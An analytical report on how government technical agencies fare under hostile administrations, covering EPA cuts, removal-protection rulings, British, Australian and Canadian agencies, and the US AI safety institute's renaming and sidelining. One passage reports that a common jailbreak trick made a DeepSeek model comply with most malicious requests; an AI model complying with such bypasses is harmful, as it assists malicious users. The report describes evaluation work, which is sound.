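*EPA Staffing Hits 40-Year Low As Trump Targets Its Public Health Experts* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) reports the most recent figure as a 24 percent fall, which implies a starting staff of about 16,900. The federal data probably include some employees that the EPA left out of its own count. By either count, the EPA lost a larger share of its staff in one year than in the three years to 1983, though it still had about 2,000 more people than at the 1983 low.

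It also lost more experience. Those who left at the end of 2025 had served a median of 30.3 years, compared with 10.8 for those who stayed, and most of the agency's team leaders left during the year. A sympathetic successor in 2029 would have fewer veterans to call on than Ruckelshaus had in 1983.

The administration argued that closing the research office would bring scientists' work closer to the agency's legal duties, which isn't an unreasonable aim. The EPA moved hundreds of technical experts into its air, water and chemical offices and said all laboratory work would continue. It also set up a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions to support rulemaking and help the states.

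The research has lost independence. The new office sits inside the administrator's office, and Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that political priorities now influence the research. Two weeks before the EPA announced the layoffs, it put employees on leave for signing a public "declaration of dissent". Of the four things that can survive a hostile government, the freedom to report unwelcome findings probably suffered most here, even if every laboratory stayed open.

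The courts did little to stop this. On 8 July 2025 the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on layoffs across the government, without deciding whether any particular agency's plan was legal. The EPA announced its own layoffs ten days later. The environmental statutes tell the administrator to carry out research but mostly leave him to decide who does it.

Congress refused the administration's budget request but did not reverse the departures. The January 2026 law that funded the Chemical Safety Board cut the EPA's operating budget by only 4 percent and required the agency to keep enough staff to fulfil its legal obligations. The Environmental Protection Network, a group that defends the agency, calculates that this would take 15,500 people. But Congress wrote no number into the law, so the administrator can argue that 12,800 are enough. The EPA said only that it would follow the law.

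At the end of 2026 the EPA still had its statutes, most of its budget and about four fifths of its staff. Some people who want to restore its capacity do not want its old structure back. *Don't Rebuild the EPA We Had. Build the One We Need* (2026), an essay in Observer by a professor of sustainability, proposes that the air, water and health programmes jointly review problems that cross their boundaries, such as data centres.

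### Can a president dismiss the commissioners?

Some statutes also protect agency leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement over policy was not enough. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in Humphrey's Executor v. United States in 1935, and Congress wrote similar rules for dozens of other commissions.

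In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the FTC commissioners' protection from removal violated the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

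The administration had argued that the president could dismiss commissioners at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. He reasoned that officials who enforce the law use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them, and voters can then blame him when things go wrong. Roberts added that independence doesn't take politics out of an agency, because shielding it from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it, citing a 2001 article that Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, wrote as a law professor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history supports his point about Congress, since its members' protection from dismissal did nothing to protect them from a Senate appropriator in 1998.

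Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no rule about removal and that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her warning that the decision turns the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". The dissenters also thought that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if they had not been independent of the president. A simpler practical argument for protecting commissioners at technical agencies is that they have a reason to avoid unwelcome safety findings if they can be fired for making them.

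However, protection from dismissal helps whoever holds the post, including an agency's opponents. William Humphrey, whose case established the rule in 1935, was an FTC commissioner who called the agency "an instrument of oppression". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him because he wanted the FTC to do more. A hostile president can also fill protected seats with hostile commissioners, whom the next president would struggle to remove.

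The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The same reasoning very likely applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it issues binding rules, licences and fines. In that case, Christopher Hanson's dismissal from the commission in 2025 would be lawful.

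On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In Trump v. Cook, it voted five to four to keep in force an order that stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her case continues. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reads the decision narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had denied her the chance to answer its accusations. The Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". On either reading, the decision gives other agencies little protection.

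The law is less clear for bodies that only investigate and advise. The Court left open whether an agency with no executive power may keep its independence, and it said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. A revived Office of Technology Assessment would presumably qualify. The Chemical Safety Board might also qualify because it cannot order companies to do anything, but it is part of the executive branch, and no court has yet decided the question.

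The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. This would restrain a president who wants an agency to do more but help one who wants it to do less, as when Trump's dismissals in 2025 left two commissions without a quorum.

Removal protection would have done little for the agencies that suffered most in 2025, because an ordinary change of administration would soon have brought each a new head anyway. The heads of USAID and the EPA never had this protection, and the Supreme Court took it from the CFPB's director in 2020.

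### Which parts of a statute did the work

The Institute of Education Sciences, which runs research and statistics for the US Department of Education, also has its own statute and specific duties. The administration cut its staff from 192 to 22 between January 2025 and January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* (2026), which summarises a GAO report. The institute's acting director had estimated that it needed the equivalent of 166 full-time staff to meet its legal duties.

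| | USAID | CFPB | EPA | Education institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the main legal duties | Mostly the president | The bureau | The administrator | The institute |
| Source of money | Appropriations | Federal Reserve | Appropriations | Appropriations |
| Lawsuits against the cuts | Won payment for past work | Won an injunction | Did not stop the layoffs | Failed for lack of standing |
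| Staff | Over 10,000 to a close-out team | 1,723 to 1,174 | 16,155 to 12,849 | 192 to 22 |

Specific duties protected an agency most when Congress had given them to the agency itself. Judge Jackson could compare the CFPB's planned staff with the tasks the law required the agency to perform. By contrast, the main foreign aid law gives most of its powers to the president, who had delegated them to USAID through the State Department and could take them back. The 1998 act protected USAID's existence but gave a court few specific duties to measure the cuts against.

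But the education institute also had duties, and even an official estimate of the staff they required. On 18 November 2026 a federal judge called the government's written justification for the cuts "paper-thin", yet ruled against the plaintiffs because they had not shown that the remedy they wanted would repair their own injuries. Plaintiffs must show this to have standing, which is hard when an agency produces statistics for everyone. The CFPB's defenders, by contrast, included a union whose members were about to lose their jobs and groups that relied on the bureau's services.

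Deadlines did little on their own. The institute published the full 2025 edition of its yearly report on American education 11 months after the legal deadline, with no evident penalty. Congress wrote a stronger deadline, called a "hammer," into the 1984 hazardous waste law, where missing the date would have triggered a ban. The pollution laws also let environmental groups sue the EPA over missed deadlines. Hammers and lawsuits work better for rules than for research, since it is hard to think of a penalty that would fall on industry because a statistical report came out late.

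Separate funding helped the CFPB survive, but a court had to protect that money from the bureau's own acting director. Ordinary appropriations protected agencies even less. The education institute entered fiscal 2027 with $687 million unspent, and EPA staff left even though Congress refused to halve the agency's budget.

On this evidence, a right for outsiders to sue protected agencies more than any other feature of a statute, but only when the statute also set duties specific enough for a judge to enforce. This conclusion rests mainly on the CFPB's case, which is still unresolved. In 2025 an appeals panel ruled against the injunction by a single vote. The staff were protected in the meantime because the first order came within a week, before most of them had gone, and because the panel's ruling never took effect.

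## How do technical agencies fare in parliamentary systems?

In a parliamentary system, the governing party or coalition normally controls the lower house, so it can usually pass a law to close an agency, whereas a US president cannot repeal an agency's statute alone. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. Many agencies have no statute, and a minister can close them with an announcement. Dommett and Skelcher (2014), in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, note that the usual explanation for why agencies survive, their legal structure, comes from studies of the US federal government, and that parliamentary systems offer more opportunity for reform.

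Some agencies in parliamentary systems survive a change of government even when the new government wants to abolish them. An Australian climate body closed within a day or so of a new government taking office in 2013, but two others that the same government wanted to abolish survived. In Britain, the party in power seems to matter less than the individual minister.

### Ministers and their predecessors' agencies

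Executive agencies are among the easiest British bodies to close. Margaret Thatcher's government began creating them after a 1988 report. According to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back*, the report recommended agencies to run services within a policy and budget set by a department. An executive agency remains legally part of its department, so ministers can normally create or end one without a new law. The UK AI Security Institute is an office inside a department and has no more legal protection than an executive agency.

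In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues used survival models like those Lewis used for the United States to study whether changes of government, prime minister and departmental minister affected the survival of UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies attracted a lot of media attention.

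Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close than those that did well, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. This counts against the explanation ministers usually give, that the old organisation was failing and a new one will do better. The closures weren't necessarily arbitrary, though, since an agency can meet all its targets while doing work that a minister reasonably considers unnecessary.

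The finding implies that a minister with no hostility to an agency's work may still close it, in order to replace it with a new one and take credit for the replacement. The American studies largely miss this danger. An agency cannot guard against it by doing its job well, and publicity, which helped the EPA in 1983, may make the agency a more attractive target.

### Why a government might spare its critics

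In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied the bodies that British governments deliberately keep further from ministers, such as energy and broadcasting regulators, grant-giving councils and expert committees. They left out executive agencies, so their work and James's cover different parts of the state. Of the 723 bodies they followed from 1985 to 2008, 420 ended, at a median age of ten years. The rate was about 7 percent a year, roughly twice that in Lewis's data, though part of the gap arises because they counted mergers and even name changes as endings.

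Their main hypothesis concerns what economists call credible commitment. Suppose a government wants a company to build a power station. Once the company has spent the money, the government has a reason to force electricity prices down, because voters will like it and the company can't move the station. The company can foresee this and may refuse to build. The government can't solve the problem by promising not to force prices down, or even by passing a law against it, because Parliament can repeal any law. It can let an independent regulator set prices instead, but that reassures investors only if closing the regulator would hurt the government.

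Greasley and Hanretty thought that the cost was the government's reputation. If ministers abolish an energy regulator, investors will trust them less, and the same should apply to bodies that assure the public of fair decisions or of honest expert advice. A council that represents consumers makes no such promise, so ministers should find it easier to close. The two researchers sorted the bodies by purpose and estimated how each trait changed the yearly risk of ending:

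| Trait | Hazard multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates, compared with representing a group | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Supplies expertise, compared with representing a group | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Assures fairness, compared with representing a group | 0.73 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory committee | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
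| Government further right by one standard deviation | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |
| Government further from the founders' politics by one standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |

(The article prints different ranges for these multiples, apparently because it added the margin of error for each weight directly to the multiple. The ranges above come from the weights themselves.)

Regulators had about half the risk of representative bodies. Expert bodies probably had a somewhat lower risk too, but that estimate, which matters most for agencies that measure and advise, is only just distinguishable from no effect. Abolishing an energy regulator has consequences for ministers because investors notice, but it is less clear who would notice the loss of an expert committee.

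The last row shows that changes in government policy since an agency's founding made no difference to its risk. This surprised the researchers, because American studies had found a large effect and a British government faces fewer obstacles. They suggest that British founders may not build their own preferences into agencies as American founders do, that each party may fear retaliation when it next loses power, or that agencies adjust enough to satisfy new ministers.

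Another reason for caution is that the governing party changed only once in those years, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. Greasley and Hanretty's left–right scores, drawn from the wording of budget speeches, also vary within a party's time in office, but they may not capture what an incoming party wants to undo. The result is compatible with James's, since a new minister from the same party can want to replace a predecessor's agency.

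Agencies were at greater risk under right-wing governments than under left-wing ones when government debt was low or moderate, but the reverse was true when debt was high. Greasley and Hanretty had predicted that debt would worry the left more, because the right may welcome it as a limit on its opponents' spending.

### Three Australian bodies, one hostile government

Australia after the September 2013 election is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition had promised to repeal the Labor government's carbon price and abolish several climate bodies. It tried to close all three bodies described here, but only two were established by statute. Australia also has an elected Senate that can reject bills outright, and the government often lacks a majority there.

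Australia's Labor government set up the Climate Commission in 2011 to explain climate science to the public, but did not establish it by statute. Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission* reports that Greg Hunt, the new environment minister, phoned the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery, to tell him the body had closed. Ministers had taken office the day before. Hunt said his department would take over the commission's advice and analysis, avoiding duplication and saving A$1.6 million a year, according to *Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013).

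Australia's Climate Change Authority advised the government on emissions targets under a 2011 act. It came out of negotiations in a multi-party committee and was modelled on Britain's Committee on Climate Change (The Conversation, *Ignored by the government, shrunk by resignations*). Ministers argued that the Authority existed mainly to serve the carbon price and would have no purpose once Parliament had repealed the price (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14*). Given that view of its role, the case for closing it was reasonable.

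Labor and the Greens voted the bill down in the Senate on 3 March 2014, as The New Daily's *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority* (2014) reported. After new senators took their seats that July, the government needed help from Clive Palmer, a mining businessman whose small party had several senators. They helped repeal the carbon price, but Palmer insisted on keeping the Authority and having it study emissions trading.

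The Authority's staff had already fallen from 32 in 2013 to 18 in June 2014, and then to about a dozen, according to a report published by the Parliament of Australia. Four of its nine members resigned. In 2014–15 it received no appropriation and operated on A$3.6 million from what its accounts call "related parties", presumably other government bodies. The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2015–16* describes funding due to stop at the end of 2016, a forced move from Melbourne to Canberra, and a government policy of closing the Authority through legislation that had not been scheduled.

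Some of this shrinkage was justified, because the end of the carbon price removed much of the Authority's work. But the government also stopped using the Authority for the work that remained. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Abbott took advice on Australia's new emissions target from a committee in his own department, according to RenewEconomy's *Ignored by government, shrunk by resignations*. He chose much smaller cuts than the Authority had recommended. Its chairman, Bernie Fraser, a former central bank governor, resigned that September after a long period of bad relations with the minister, according to The Conversation's *Bernie Fraser quits Climate Change Authority after difficulties with Hunt*.

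The Authority formally kept its freedom to publish. Under its act, the minister could not direct the content of its reviews. But he appointed its members, and in 2015–16 he named five new ones, including the chair. When the Authority published its advice on climate policy in 2016, two of the earlier members, Clive Hamilton and David Karoly, issued a dissenting report, arguing that the majority had fitted its advice to what the government would accept.

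The third body, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), lends to and invests in renewable energy and efficiency projects. A 2012 act gave it a fund of A$10 billion. The Senate rejected a bill to abolish it in December 2013 and again in June 2014, the second time by 35 votes to 28, according to RenewEconomy's *CEFC repeal bill rejected*. The second rejection allowed Abbott to call an election for every seat in both chambers, but he never did. The government introduced a third bill within days but never won the votes it needed from six of the eight senators outside the main parties, a number calculated in The Guardian's *Double dissolution trigger provided by Senate rejection of bill to abolish CEFC* (2014).

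The CEFC kept investing throughout. On the day of the second vote, it announced that it would keep fulfilling the "positive duty" its act imposed and that its portfolio had reached about A$700 million (CEFC's *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (2014)). In 2015 ministers tried to use their power over its investment rules to stop it financing wind farms, but the government dropped the ban after Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott. By 2017 the government expected the CEFC's staff to grow from 80 to 101, while the budget gave the Climate Change Authority no new funds, according to RenewEconomy's *Budget papers reveal jobs to grow at CEFC*.

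| | Climate Commission | Climate Change Authority | CEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Public information | Advice on targets | Investment |
| Statute | None | 2011 act | 2012 act |
| Source of money | Department | Yearly budget | Fund set up by its act |
| Attempt to abolish it | Closed by telephone, September 2013 | Senate rejected the bill, March 2014 | Senate rejected two bills, 2013 and 2014 |
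| Staff | All posts ended | 32 in 2013, 16 in 2016 | 80, due to rise to 101, in 2017 |

The government wanted to close all three bodies but closed only the one it could abolish without the Senate. This is good evidence that a statute protects an agency's legal existence when the government doesn't control both chambers. It is weaker evidence about the commission's work, which cost little and which Hunt could easily assign to his department.

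Both the CEFC and the Authority had a statute, so money more likely explains why the CEFC grew while the Authority shrank. The CEFC's act credited its fund with A$2 billion a year for five years, so ministers could not cut off its funding through the yearly budget, and its investments earned a return. The Authority depended on the yearly budget for nearly everything. James and his colleagues found something similar in Britain, where agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament had some protection from closure. The CEFC also had borrowers and co-investors with money at stake, who had put more than A$1.8 billion into its projects by June 2014.

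Because the Authority's statute was still in force when Labor returned to power in 2022, the new government could restore the Authority's budget without having to found a new body. It also gave the Authority a larger role in setting targets. In September 2025 the government adopted the full range the Authority had recommended for 2035, a cut of 62 to 70 percent from 2005 levels. The Authority published another annual report the next month (Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025)). The statute of the US Office of Technology Assessment also survives, but no government has yet used it this way.

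### When the upper house is weaker

Britain's coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats reviewed 901 public bodies in 2010 and planned to abolish 192 of them and merge 118. A body could stay independent of ministers if it did technical work, needed to be politically impartial or had to establish facts independently. Those tests should have favoured expert bodies, but a committee of MPs complained that the government had not defined them clearly. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had advised governments since 1970, and the Sustainable Development Commission had no basis in statute, and ministers had closed both by spring 2011.

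Ministers asked Parliament for power to abolish or merge the statutory bodies by order, without a separate act for each. They listed about 150 other bodies to which they could later have extended this power, but the government dropped the list after the House of Lords objected. Ministers also gave up a plan to transfer the work of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics, after most respondents to a public consultation opposed it.

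Parliament created the Food Standards Agency by statute in 1999 to make food safety regulation more credible after a decade of food scares, including BSE. The agriculture ministry had previously been responsible for both food safety and promoting farming. Greasley and Hanretty report that the agency soon declined to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. Press reports in 2010 suggested that the new government would abolish it. The government kept the agency but moved responsibility for food authenticity and for labelling, on which the agency had opposed retailers' interests, back to ministerial departments. In 2013 inspectors found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

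While closing some bodies, the government created others as executive agencies, the form that is easiest to close. In *Executive decisions*, Jenkins and Gold (2011) counted eight planned executive agencies and objected to ministers making them the default. One was Public Health England, which in 2013 took over the work of the Health Protection Agency, a statutory body. In August 2020, during the pandemic, health secretary Matt Hancock announced that he would replace Public Health England. His party had led the government that created it, so a measure of party hostility like Lewis's would have shown no added risk of closure.

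Canada's experience under Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, suggests that a statute gives an agency little protection when the government controls both chambers. After the 2011 election, Harper had majorities in both the lower house and the appointed Senate. In 2012 his government repealed the 1993 act governing the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, which advised on combining environmental protection with economic growth. The repeal was one item in a budget bill of more than 400 pages. The environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that the Round Table dated from before the internet, when Canada had few other sources of such research. Another minister, John Baird, objected to paying for reports that promoted a carbon tax when voters had rejected one.

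Kent's argument was similar to Packard's against the Office of Technology Assessment, and it may have been right. Baird openly objected to the findings. A budget bill was a convenient way to act on either objection because, unless members first won an amendment, they could vote against the closure only by voting against the whole bill.

Canada also lost technical capacity in ways that did not require repealing a law. Harper's government ended the post of national science adviser in 2008, and in 2010 it replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. Munir Sheikh, the head of Statistics Canada, resigned when the minister implied that the agency supported the change. The agency kept its statute and most of its work, but its figures for small towns became less reliable. Justin Trudeau's government restored the compulsory form within days of taking office in 2015.

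### Continuing without the state

Some agencies carry on as private bodies after governments close them. Five days after Hunt's telephone call, Flannery and other former commissioners relaunched the Climate Commission as the Climate Council, a non-profit organisation (*Donors help reopen axed Australian climate watchdog*, 2013). More than 16,000 people gave over A$1.1 million within ten days (Climate Council's *Our Story*), enough to cover roughly two thirds of the commission's yearly running costs.

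The new council still publishes on climate science more than a decade later, but it calls itself a "fearless champion" of climate solutions, whereas the commission's job was to inform the public. An organisation that depends on donors who were angry with a government has a strong incentive to campaign, and that government's voters have less reason to treat it as neutral.

The Danish Board of Technology changed less. Parliament set it up in the 1980s, partly in response to the American Office of Technology Assessment, and it became known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes recommendations. The new centre-left government ended its state grant in the 2012 budget, and the board continued as a non-profit foundation. It sold its skill at running public consultations, and European research programmes became important customers. It kept its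 method and much of its expertise, but it was no longer parliament's official adviser, and customers had more influence over which subjects it studied.

Canada's Experimental Lakes Area needed a provincial government's help to survive. Scientists there have added pollutants to whole lakes since the late 1960s to study the effects, and their results helped persuade governments to limit phosphates in detergents. In 2012, Stephen Harper's federal government announced that it would stop funding the site. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research institute, took it over in 2014 with money from Ontario. The province also had to agree to the transfer because the lakes are on provincial land.

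These three bodies could move because their work did not need legal powers. Flannery's colleagues mainly needed published research and an audience. The Climate Change Authority would have been harder to reproduce privately, because its act lets either chamber of Parliament request a review from it. A private food standards agency could test ready meals for horse meat, but it could not order a shop to stop selling them.

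## How have government AI safety institutes fared since 2025?

Most government AI safety institutes cannot order a company to do anything, so in principle a private body could take over their work, as Australia's Climate Council did for the Climate Commission. But a private body would lack government testers' access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and companies lend those testers unreleased models partly because a government is asking.

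All the institutes described below still operate. The British institute has kept its budget and has some influence across government. The American institute still tests models, but by November 2026 it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its findings, and had staff reporting informally to the White House.

### The United States founds an institute and renames it

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. It also directed NIST, the measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing models. Two days later, during the first international summit on AI safety, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The order did not mention the institute, which the Commerce Department set up under its existing powers. In Carpenter and Lewis's data,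 agencies created this way faced about twice the risk of being abolished as agencies created by statute.

The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested one model from each company and published the results. In October Biden made the US institute the industry's main point of contact in government for such tests.

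Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it. But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and that month Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The institute's position stayed unclear until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission.

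| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry develop and secure commercial AI |
| Risks named | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| American models | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing |
| Foreign models | No special emphasis | Assess rivals' systems, including for hidden back doors |
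| Work abroad | Build a network of similar institutes | Oppose foreign rules that burden American firms |

The new text drops individual rights and most of the language of safety. It keeps testing for dangerous abilities, which was already the institute's main technical work, and CAISI remained the industry's main contact for that testing. The text also adds two tasks, assessing rivals' models and opposing foreign regulation, that an administration hostile to AI regulation could want. By Lewis's rule the institute survived, because it stayed in NIST and kept its main function.

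### Testing under the new name

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The evaluation was useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. Its publication is therefore weak evidence that CAISI could have published something the administration disliked.

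CAISI found problems in American products too. The same month, OpenAI announced that the centre had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, and that the company had fixed them within a working day.

CAISI's budget is small. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave it up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, about the same as in 2024. NIST's managers can spend less than that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, puts the year's total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology.

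By May 2026 CAISI also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements.

### Is the centre sidelined?

Transformer, an online publication whose main funder also pays for work on AI risks, argues that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". Its main evidence is how the government treated Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department placed under export controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CAISI also played only a minor part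 in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The centre went through three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then. Managing that much larger agency leaves him little time to argue for the centre.

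In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The halt in publication matters more than the vacant director's post, which one appointment could fill, because outsiders now cannot tell how many models CAISI tests, what it finds, or whether anyone acts on the results.

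There is also evidence that officials and companies want the centre's work. The number of companies that have agreements with it grew from two to five under an administration that had shown little interest in AI safety. It still employs specialists few other parts of government could match, such as Paul Christiano, who led model alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Even Transformer, which argues that CAISI is sidelined, notes reports that it will have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for AI models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that by October the centre was part of the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release.

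Both views can be right. Officials seem to want CAISI's tests more than its advice, and no law requires them or the companies to listen to that advice. The White House Council on Environmental Quality had the same weakness in 1981, though the president also did not want its work.

Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the American centre contributes less, but the evidence is limited because companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

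### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three years. The order applies to official communications and other documents that are not statutes. An executive order could not have changed the centre's name if Congress had written it into law.

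The same day, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists the accord's commitments as internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards. None of these requires a government tester. By early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance, so a role for CAISSI remained possible.

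On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names the other three leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, although the force covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which CAISI also works on. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, and the White House may extend its work or hand it to another body.

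A week later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters, which relayed the report, said they would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers.

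According to ABC News, two former officials gave a similar account on 8 November, saying the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

Supporters say the move could fix the problem Transformer described, because testers who sit near the president's advisers are more likely to influence a decision like the one on Mythos. Some also hope it will bring more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Political influence has already affected the EPA's research in a similar way. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress and the courts to review, because there is no written order to examine.

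Losing three senior people also reduces the capacity of an organisation this small. If they take their work with them, the government could end up with a stronger testing function and a weaker centre, similar to what happened to the National Biological Service when its scientists joined the Geological Survey.

### Attempts to give the centre a statute

Congress has not established the institute in law. Bipartisan bills to do so passed the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee in 2024, but neither became law before that Congress ended. Two senators who had backed the earlier Senate bill, Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington), introduced a new one in February 2026.

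On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan attempt to put existing programmes into law. The draft would have authorised $100 million for the centre and moved it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also have licensed the independent organisations that audit AI companies. Companies would have had to hire a licensed auditor but could have ignored its advice.

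The draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, and most Democrats thought that provision too broad. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft's sponsors therefore split the package into 11 bills. This separated the centre from the dispute over state laws and let each bill go to the committee responsible for its subject, whereas the full draft would have had to go through as many as eight committees.

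On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act. (Saxena dates the committee's votes to July, but Transformer also puts them in the last week of June.) The bill would establish the centre in law, give it another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

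Obernolte thought $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps a new bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for this bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

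Congress would also have to appropriate the $20 million each year. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects the centre could then do what it does now "a little bit better". The bill would make the centre harder to close, but a statutory body can still lose most of its staff, as the education institute did in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would go further. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This power would make technical evidence about models much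 more important, but the secretary could seek that evidence from someone other than the institute.

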